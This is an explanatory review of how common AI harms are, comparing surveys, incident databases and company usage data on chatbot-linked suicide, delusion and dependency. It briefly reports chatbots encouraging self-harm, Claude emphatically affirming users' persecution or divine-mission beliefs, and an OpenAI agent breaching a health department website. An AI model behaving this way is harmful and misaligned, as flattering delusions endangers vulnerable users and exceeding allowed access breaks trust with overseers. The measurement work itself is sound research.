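# Measuring how common AI harms are: population surveys, incident databases and platform data

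## What would it mean to know how common an AI harm is?

To measure how common AI harms are is to estimate how many people hurt themselves, lose money or become dependent in connection with AI systems, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments have long made such estimates for diseases, injuries and crimes. Many numbers have been published for AI, but they appear to contradict one another, and there is no agreed estimate.

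Suicide and self-harm give a clear example. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found twelve entries for 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, between 13% and 19% of teenage chatbot users say that a chatbot has encouraged them toward illegal or risky acts, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

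All three figures can be true because each measures something different, and none is a count of people who came to harm because of a chatbot. The twelve are database entries. Only six of them are about an individual person, and one of the others concerns OpenAI's own statement about its suicidal users. The 0.15% are people who wrote about suicide to ChatGPT, regardless of what it answered or what they did afterwards. The teenagers were recalling anything a chatbot had ever told them. The top of their range, 18.7%, is the share with encouragement to act unethically or illegally, while the share with exposure to suicidal messages is 13.0%, according to the journal abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*.

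### Cases, populations and periods

Epidemiology, the study of how illness and injury are distributed in populations, has terms for distinguishing different measures of how common a harm is. A case definition is a set of written criteria for deciding whether an event counts as a case of the harm. The denominator is the number of people, conversations or uses that could have involved harm, and dividing the count of harms by it gives a rate. Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition, or had an experience, within a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period.

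A harm can have several correct prevalence figures, depending on the period they cover. Suppose a town has 10,000 chatbot users, and its doctors can identify chatbot dependency without error. On 1 January, 100 users are dependent, so the point prevalence, the share affected at one moment, is 1%. During the year, another 60 become dependent for the first time. The incidence is therefore 60 new cases a year, and the 12-month prevalence, the share dependent at any point in the year, is 1.6% (160 people). Another 240 had been dependent but recovered before January, so the lifetime prevalence, the share who have ever been dependent, is 4% (400 people) at the end of the year.

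When numbers are steady, point prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average length of a case, so the average case in this town lasts about 100/60 years, or 20 months. A treatment that halved that time would eventually halve the point prevalence without changing the incidence. Point prevalence suits dependency because dependency is a state that people enter and leave. For events such as suicide attempts or losses to fraud, the useful figures are the incidence and the share of people with at least one in the past 12 months.

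Surveys show how much the period matters. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of the young respondents had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily, or about 8% and 1% of all respondents. OpenAI's 0.15% covers a single week. For a stable set of users, the yearly figure would still be 0.15% if the same people showed the same signs every week, but 7.8% if no one showed them in more than one week.

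### From use to caused harm

A measure of how common a harm is needs to define the event being counted, as well as the population and period. A woman who has suicidal thoughts and opens a chatbot to talk about them is using a chatbot while vulnerable, but nothing has yet gone wrong. If the chatbot replies that her family would be better off without her, she has received a bad response. If she then injures herself and her sister finds the conversation, the injury is a chatbot-linked harm, meaning a harm that a person, record or report connects with chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it. It is a chatbot-caused harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the chatbot.

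People often confuse these four, usually by treating evidence of use as evidence of damage. OpenAI's 0.15% measures vulnerable use. The teenagers' answers measure the bad responses they remember. Most individual cases in the incident database are chatbot-linked harms. The injury of someone who tells an interviewer that a chatbot made things worse is also a linked harm, because that person cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. A linked harm need not involve a bad response. The woman in the example might have received careful replies and a helpline number and still injured herself, and the conversation might even have delayed the injury. *AI Safety*, the Stanford Center for Digital Health's summary of a workshop on chatbot harms, reports that participants asked for a similar separation between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them and the user's circumstances.

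### How health agencies count

Health agencies call this kind of counting surveillance. *Introduction to Surveillance*, training material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health-related data" and the prompt delivery of the results to people who can act on them.

Passive reporting is the most common form of public health surveillance. Doctors and laboratories notify the authorities when they find a listed disease, such as hepatitis A. This is cheap, covers a whole country and reveals outbreaks and trends, but it misses everyone who never saw a doctor. In active case-finding, officials look for cases themselves, for example by phoning every guest after a wedding where some fell ill. This costs far more per case, and the American College of Preventive Medicine's *Overview of Public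 Health Surveillance* associates it with outbreaks, when a nearly complete count is worth the money.

Sentinel surveillance relies on a few selected sites that report thoroughly. In the standard example, influenza, these sites send in virus specimens each year for genetic analysis. Oregon State University's *Surveillance* explains that agencies choose this method when they need high-quality data that passive reporting cannot supply but lack the means for a full active search. Record review uses existing files. A cancer registry aims to capture every diagnosis in the population it covers, which lets researchers follow new cases and survival.

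In a household survey, researchers question a sample of the public. The US Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, for example, interviews adults by telephone about smoking, drinking and other habits. A survey can reach people whose problems were never recorded, and it provides the denominator for a rate because it also counts people who answer no. All of these methods depend on what CDC's *Lesson 5* calls a clear, functional definition of the health problem.

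Numbers on AI harms come from three main sources, each roughly comparable to one of these methods. An incident database is a public collection of reported AI harms, mostly from news stories and submissions. It resembles passive reporting, except that no doctor has examined the case and its inclusion often depends on an editor's interest. Platform telemetry is data that a company records about the use of its own product, including automated classification of conversations. It is closest to record review, but the company holds the records and chooses what to publish. Population surveys question either a probability sample, in which every member of the covered population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, or an opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys, usually for rewards. Surveys can detect private harms, but they depend on memory and honesty. Mengesha and colleagues, whose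 own method starts from incident databases, concede that some harms, such as self-harm with chatbots, are too private or diffuse for individual reports and need to be studied through surveys and company data instead.

### The denominator problem

A count of incidents cannot show why reported AI harms have risen, as *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains. If reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may have become more willing to report harms or better at detecting failures, or twice as much AI may be in use. These explanations call for quite different policies.

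The problem can be solved for self-driving cars, because companies in the United States must report crashes and regulators can find out how far the cars have driven. If a fleet has 100 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 200 crashes in 40 million miles the next (invented figures again), the count has doubled but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 crashes per million miles. Regulators can compare such rates between companies, places and years.

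Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio, have no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles travelled. Researchers could divide the number of deepfake harms by the number of synthetic files, the number of people who saw one, or the number of situations in which one could do damage. Nobody counts any of these, and there is no agreement on which to use. A rise in recorded incidents might therefore reflect a worsening threat, better detection tools or more press coverage.

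Even in a well-documented setting, a rate of harm can have several possible denominators. For hospitals, Santoro considers AI outputs, decisions that clinicians make with AI, and patient encounters in which an AI system is running. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so one injury could be reported as one in several hundred outputs or one in one encounter. Santoro adds that a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would still not show that AI caused them, because that requires a comparison with unassisted care.

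Santoro calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. That seems too strong for chatbots. Companies know how many users, conversations and messages they have, even if outsiders don't, and a survey of people already includes a denominator. Deciding what counts as a case for the numerator is at least as hard.

### What a definition does to a number

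The use of AI for mental health is a good test case because it is not in itself a harm and ought to be easier to count. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that between 3% and 70% of AI users do it. These two figures measure different things. The 3% comes from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which classed 131,484 of 4.5 million Claude conversations as emotional. That is a share of conversations, so someone who uses Claude mostly for programming and occasionally for comfort adds very little to it. For the 70%, the review cites a survey of American teenagers about AI companions by the non-profit Common Sense Media. The review's own table lists the same survey at 12%, the share who had used AI for emotional or mental health support.

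Bodner and colleagues estimate about 27%, a weighted average over 19 surveys (30% without weights), but say that an exact figure remains impossible. Their caution is justified, because it is hard to say what population the 27% describes. The average mixes Indonesians who treat AI as a friend with parents who say that their child turns to it for comfort, and the surveys do not all use the same denominator. The results also vary with survey quality. The five surveys that verified who was answering average 19%, while the other fourteen average 35.8%. Estimates differ even within one country. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares two samples of about 1,800 US adults, one giving 24% and the other 35%.

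Two American surveys ten weeks apart disagree far more than that. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, report that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) gives a figure of 53.6%.

| | Gottfried and colleagues | George Mason University |
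|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17–23 February 2026 | 5–8 December 2025 |
| Wording | Ever use AI chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | Use AI "to help manage stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs" |
| Base | All US adults | All respondents, US adults |
| Sample | 5,119 members of a panel with random recruitment, now by postal address | 507 people from a marketplace of online survey suppliers |
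| Result | 10% | 53.6% |

Both percentages are of adults in general, so the gap doesn't come from different denominators. (Among chatbot users alone, the Pew figure is 20%.) Wording must explain part of it. "AI" includes wellness apps as well as chatbots, and managing stress is broader than emotional support; someone who asks a chatbot to plan a less hectic week could fairly say yes. But it is implausible that wording explains the whole gap. Only 49% of the adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues use a chatbot for any purpose, which is less than the share of the George Mason sample that uses AI for mental health. George Mason University reports 80% at ages 25 to 34, while Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a headline figure of 20% for adults under 30.

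Chance does not explain the difference either, since a random sample of 507 would be off by only about four percentage points either way. The remaining explanation is who answered. The George Mason University sample, which the university calls nationally representative, matches the population on gender, age, ethnicity and region, but people who take surveys through online suppliers may still be atypical in their use of AI. The questionnaire also ran in a chat-style interface, which may have put off people who dislike chatbots. The Pew panel has its own weakness, a cumulative response rate of 3% across all stages of recruitment. Still, it began with random selection and includes people who answer by telephone, so its 10% is a much better estimate for the country.

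Surveys often differ in both wording and sampling, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held the data fixed and changed only the definition. The study ran an automated classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The broad definition required only a peripheral mental health theme, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it. The broad figure is 23 times the narrow one, while the sampling error on either is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

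The broad figure of 4.90% may be too high. In a check against human judgement on 370 conversations, the classifier correctly excluded 95% of those unrelated to mental health. If it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations across the whole collection, these errors alone would produce about as many hits as the broad definition found in total. The check is too small to measure the error rate that precisely, but the true share could be well below 4.90%.

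McBain and colleagues recommend that future counts separate crisis or high-risk conversations, clinically framed ones, and broad emotional or interpersonal ones. This would stop readers from treating a count of emergencies as a rival to a count of everyday worries. The boundaries between these tiers would still be imprecise, though. The two people who read the 370 test conversations used the same written criteria but disagreed about whether 22 of them involved mental health at all.

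## What do incident databases show about frequency?

The two best-known databases of AI incidents both build their entries from news stories, one by hand and the other almost automatically. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Volunteers submit stories through a web form, and an editor decides whether each story describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's definition of an incident. The definition covers any alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

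Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with the people who run the database that most contributors submit stories they happen to read. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 items, and anonymous contributors had sent in another 934. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each while most had submitted one, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. The total therefore depends partly on what a few people read and have time to submit.

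The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events", of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (AI has led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common label. Another model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match.

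The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days. A later article, such as a report on a lawsuit that parents file months after a death, is likely to become a separate entry.

In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-November the AIID's numbering had reached 1828, and the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. The monitor is growing by more than 20 entries a day and the AIID by about two.

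The number of entries in either database does not equal the number of victims. The monitor's new entries on 10 November included a man who had used ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid, but also a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. A single AIID entry can cover many victims, such as one from November about a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that prosecutors accuse of defrauding more than 20,000 people.

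### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Suppose 10,000 people suffer an injury similar to that of the woman who injured herself and whose sister then found her conversation with a chatbot. The pass rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Filter | What has to happen | Invented pass rate | Cases left |
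|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone else learns of the injury | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | The sister reads the chat and connects it with the injury | 10% | 500 |
| Recording | Someone saves the chat or writes the connection down | 50% | 250 |
| Disclosure | The family tells a journalist, or a lawyer who files a public claim | 4% | 10 |
| Capture | A contributor submits the story, or the news service tags it as AI | 50% | 5 |
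| Scope | An editor or a language model accepts it as an AI incident | 80% | 4 |

Because the losses multiply, only one injury in 2,500 becomes an entry. Deaths are more likely to reach the database because officials record them, relatives search the phone for an explanation, and a lawsuit may put the conversation on the public record. With pass rates of 100%, 20%, 80%, 25%, 80% and 100% (also invented), 320 of 10,000 deaths would become entries, which is 80 times the share for injuries. The database would then show equal numbers of both even if injuries were 80 times as common as deaths.

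According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to articulate, English-speaking consumers and least likely to include slow, diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model penalising people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, also warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

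Dependency is also hard to record as an incident because it does not happen on a particular day. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the difficulty of filing harms with no clear beginning or end, and failures that a popular product repeats in nearly the same form for thousands of users. Someone who spends six hours a day with an AI companion will rarely make the news unless a hospital admission or a lawsuit follows, and the database entry will then probably be about that event.

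### Searching the databases for self-harm

The twelve self-harm entries for 2025 came from the AIID, but Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases to count the US conversations in which a chatbot had responded badly. For the AIID, they wrote a script that uses a language model to pick out the matching entries and estimate how many instances of the harm each contains. For 2024, it found two matches, both suicides of individuals, and a harm count of two. The twelve matches for 2025 gave a harm count of 10,014 to 110,025.

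Six of those twelve entries were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which a chatbot had given bad replies, and three were composite stories, which describe a general pattern. One composite story was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. The other two, OpenAI's statement about its suicidal users and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas, account for the huge rise in the harm count, so the rise does not reflect ten thousand known cases. OpenAI's figure does not measure bad responses.

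The OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite stories and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The apparent increase therefore depends almost entirely on how cases are counted.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID, assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
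| AIID, entries about individuals | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

The agreement between the two threefold increases adds little support for either, because the databases draw on many of the same news stories. The counts are also tiny. If the true rate of reported cases had been the same in both years, at least six of eight cases would still fall in the second year by chance about one time in seven.

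Totals for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. Eleven concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and at least eight of those are dated 2024 or 2025. One is a Californian's suicide attempt in March 2025, so the same search would probably find more than twelve matches today. The delay in adding incidents affects counts for recent months most. The AIID's *Large language model developers* page includes the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon in April 2026, which was added only after July.

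### Can the counts show a trend?

Rising totals are weak evidence of how often harm occurs, though journalists often use them to show that it is growing. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. That is accurate for the AIID, but entries can increase without any increase in harm. If a famous lawsuit made families twice as likely to check a relative's chats and twice as likely to go public, attribution in the invented funnel above would rise to 20% and disclosure to 8%. The number of entries would then go from 4 to 16 with no additional injuries.

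Editors can cause a surge in entries by searching one place more closely. Judging by their titles, about fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton says such clusters do not measure how often harms occurred.

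According to the OECD monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks how the proportion of coverage shifts between themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. News coverage is the wrong denominator for a rate of harm, because a boom in stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the proportion of incidents without reducing harm.

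Mengesha and colleagues defend comparisons over time by arguing that stable biases cancel out. If a database records one case in 2,500 in each of two years, the ratio between the years is correct even though both totals are far too low. The argument is sound, but the biases do not appear to be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, identifies two that change over time and have opposite effects. Public attention increases the number of reports, while individual failures may stop being newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

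*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model to correct for this. The model estimates the delay between an event and its report, divides the number of incidents by a proxy for exposure, and uses Google search data to separate bursts of attention from changes in risk. The last step could remove part of a genuine increase, because a real series of deaths would also lead people to search Google.

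### Three collections of cases

Researchers have also assembled collections of cases with more detail than a database entry. Each collection gathers cases in a different way, so the mix of harms differs between them.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles in English or French, which cover 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 (57%) of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome. The abstract presents this as a share of cases, but it is a share of articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers would count ten times. The collection favours deaths, especially those that lead to lawsuits. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mention a lawsuit. The collection misses almost everyone who got worse, recovered and never spoke to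 a reporter. The articles are also weak evidence about causes, since only four of the 71 acknowledge any alternative explanation.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that 102 reports (55%) described delusional beliefs, most commonly that the AI was conscious. Four reports (2%) described a death by suicide.

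The two collections cover roughly the same months and the same kind of harm, yet suicide makes up 57% of one and 2% of the other. Neither figure estimates the share of suicides among psychiatric harms linked to chatbots. News editors favor tragic cases, while people who fill in the web form already blame a chatbot and have found a group that agrees with them. The form will miss people who are still absorbed in a delusion and see nothing wrong. The share of reports mentioning a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among those from relatives and other observers than among those from users themselves. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary signal detection, not evidence of prevalence.

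The largest collection concerns children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AIID and 141 from AIAAIC, a third public repository. Sexualisation was the most common harm to the individual child, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69.

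These figures cover all kinds of AI, including image generators and social media feeds, so they are not counts of chatbot harms. The coding also allows only one individual harm per incident, so a 14-year-old's suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot appears under loss of life and not among the 69. Fake nude images that spread through a school are discovered quickly and leave evidence, which helps explain why they dominate. Jiao and colleagues caution that dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event.

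### What passive reporting is good for

Drug regulators have used this kind of data for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report an illness that follows a vaccine or a medicine without having to show that the product caused it. In 1999, American authorities recommended suspending the use of RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine, after the national reporting system for vaccines had received fifteen reports of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. But the reports could not establish how often the vaccine caused the obstruction, because nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported or how many would have occurred anyway. Researchers had to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants to arrive at a figure of roughly one in 10,000.

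AI incident databases are a weaker version of the systems that collect reports of vaccine side effects. A vaccine report usually follows a standard form and often comes from a health professional, and the authorities know roughly how many doses have been distributed. An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) may rest on a single news article.

Still, the databases can record harms that survey designers have not thought to ask about. For example, the AIID's entries from mid-2026 include two Florida households that had lost a dog. Scammers sent them AI-generated pictures of it and asked them to pay a fictitious vet's bill. Case reports can also be more detailed than survey answers. More than half of the coded articles in the psychiatric collection drew mainly on chat logs or screenshots, which can show what a chatbot actually wrote, whereas a survey respondent would have to remember it.

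Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases set a lower bound, since the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number on record. They consider this reasonable even for a database that counts some incidents twice, because so many others go unreported. The argument works for self-harm if somebody checks the entries by hand and counts distinct people, but it does not work for the figure of 10,014. Neither count is a lower bound on chatbot-caused harm, because the entries record allegations. Six people is also a very loose bound, given that the same paper estimates from company data that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2025.

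### Would compulsory reporting help?

A legal duty to report would make the count less dependent on journalists, but existing laws have other purposes. Mengesha and colleagues summarise these laws as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. No one has a mandate to combine these reports or share them with the public. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

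The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they don't require public disclosure either. Australia may also require incident reports. In November 2026 its prime minister announced an AI regulator with powers to demand them rapidly, after an OpenAI agent had breached a health department website.

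Neither state law covers an American who injures herself after talking to a chatbot, or one who loses savings to a cloned voice. A similar injury in Europe might qualify as a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes death and serious harm to a person's health. But the provider would first have to learn of the injury and accept that its model had played a part.

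## What can companies learn from their own usage data?

A chatbot company rarely learns that a user has injured themselves, but it usually has a record of the earlier conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched such records for signs of distress and published the results as percentages. Their data cover far more people than any survey could. But the records contain only what users typed and what the chatbot replied, and the companies have to use a classifier to interpret the text.

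### From conversations to a percentage

The company first defines what counts as a case. OpenAI calls its definitions taxonomies, and they describe in detail the features of a sensitive conversation and how the model should and should not answer. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment to the model that damages the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside clinicians and safety experts review the definitions.

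An automated classifier, often a language model with written instructions, then reads the conversations and marks those that fit. People read some of the same conversations to find out how often the classifier is wrong, but their time is scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

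Finally, the company divides the number of flagged messages, conversations or accounts by the total. The resulting rate depends on which unit it counts. If 1,000 users send 50 messages each in a week, and one of them sends five about suicide, 0.1% of users meet the definition but only 0.01% of messages do.

In October 2025, OpenAI published the percentages of users and messages associated with three kinds of distress. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the user percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

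| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. OpenAI described the figures as an initial analysis that might change substantially. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, and that later figures may not be comparable.

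The announcement also mentions that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. They were not judging whether users were at risk, so their agreement rate is not evidence of how accurate the 0.15% figure is.

OpenAI tracks bad responses too, but it published only the change in their rate. After a model update, responses that broke its guidelines became an estimated 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could have been a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and 91% of its responses followed the guidelines. OpenAI cautions that the error rate on this test does not represent ordinary use.

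OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. By October, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave a total of 1.2 billion users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company said at the same time that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. A low average can hide heavy use, because even if 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT every day, they would add less than four minutes to the average. Time spent is also a poor measure of dependency, which researchers usually assess with questionnaires.

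### How small errors distort a rare rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects. Its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. Together they determine the prevalence that a company observes:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

A classifier with 80% sensitivity catches four out of five suicidal users. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags one in every thousand users who are not suicidal. Since nearly all users are not suicidal, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Solving the equation for the true share gives:

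true = (observed − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI does not publish the accuracy of its classifier, so the accuracies in the next table are hypothetical. Each row assumes a sensitivity of 80% and an observed rate of 0.15%, or 1,500 flags per million weekly users. The counts are rounded.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
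| 99.99% | 1,400 | 100 | 350 | 0.175% |
| 99.95% | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.125% |
| 99.90% | 500 | 1,000 | 125 | about 0.06% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.95% to 99.90% halves the estimated true prevalence, so OpenAI's warning about small differences matters. Specificity can't be much below 99.85% here, because the false flags alone would exceed 0.15%. These calculations assume that OpenAI published the raw share of flagged users. If it had already corrected for the classifier's errors, the 0.15% would need no adjustment.

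High specificity is harder to achieve for users than for messages, since each message is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 50 messages a week then has a 0.05% chance of a false flag that week, which matches the 99.95% row. Someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. Heavy users would therefore appear more likely to be suicidal than light users even if they were not.

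Accuracy also depends on what the classifier is reading. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested OpenAI's public moderation tool, which is not the classifier behind the October figures. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises, it had a specificity of 99.9% but a sensitivity of only 41.9%. On 794 messages from another dataset, the specificity was 89.9% and the sensitivity 88.2%. (All but one of the team work for Verily, which makes a rival filter.)

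The 99.9% specificity is based on a single false flag among 900 harmless messages, and its confidence interval runs from 99.4% to 100%. At 99.4%, false flags would make up 0.6% of all messages, four times the share that OpenAI reported for users. A company would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary cases by hand to tell a specificity of 99.95% from one of 99.90%.

An easier way to correct for false flags is to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If two-thirds of flagged users are real cases, as in the 99.95% row, the classifier has correctly flagged 0.10% of all users. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 0.125% again. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because only about one unflagged user in 4,000 is a missed case in that row. Still, OpenAI could publish its best estimates of both numbers without revealing any conversations. McBain and colleagues published theirs,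 a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so outsiders can tell that their broad estimate may be too high. False answers inflate survey estimates of rare harms in the same way.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's weekly 0.15% could mean anything from 0.15% to 7.8% a year, depending on whether the same people show the signs each week. For a constant set of users:

annual share = 52 × weekly share / average number of weeks in which an affected user shows the signs

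An average of 13 weeks gives an annual share of 0.6%, and an average of four weeks gives 1.95%. If every user had the same chance each week, regardless of what had happened before, the annual share would be 7.5%. The real figure is probably well below that, because suicidal crises tend to last or return in the same people.

OpenAI could settle the question by counting distinct accounts over 12 months, but false flags would build up. With 99.95% specificity, the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of users in a week. If it wrongly flags different people each week, that adds up to about 2.6% of users in a year, and these false flags could outnumber the real cases. An annual count would therefore need a more accurate classifier than a weekly one. It would also need a clear denominator, since many people use ChatGPT for only part of the year and the number of users keeps growing.

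### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has looked for conversations in which its chatbot Claude could mislead people or take over their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. They found, for example, that some people asked Claude to script their romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged.

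A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. It also checked for circumstances that might make things worse, including attachment to the AI, dependency and personal vulnerability. Opus summarized the conversations that stood out, and software grouped the summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

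Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, often because Claude agreed emphatically with claims about persecution or a divine mission. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The study also looked for signs that the damage had happened, such as a user who acted on a conspiracy theory or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270).

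These last two figures are the closest either company's published data come to measuring harm. Sharma and colleagues consider them likely lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false flags could inflate the figures. A classifier with a specificity of 99.95% would report a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. The design offers some protection against this, since Opus looked for actual damage only where it had already found moderate or severe potential.

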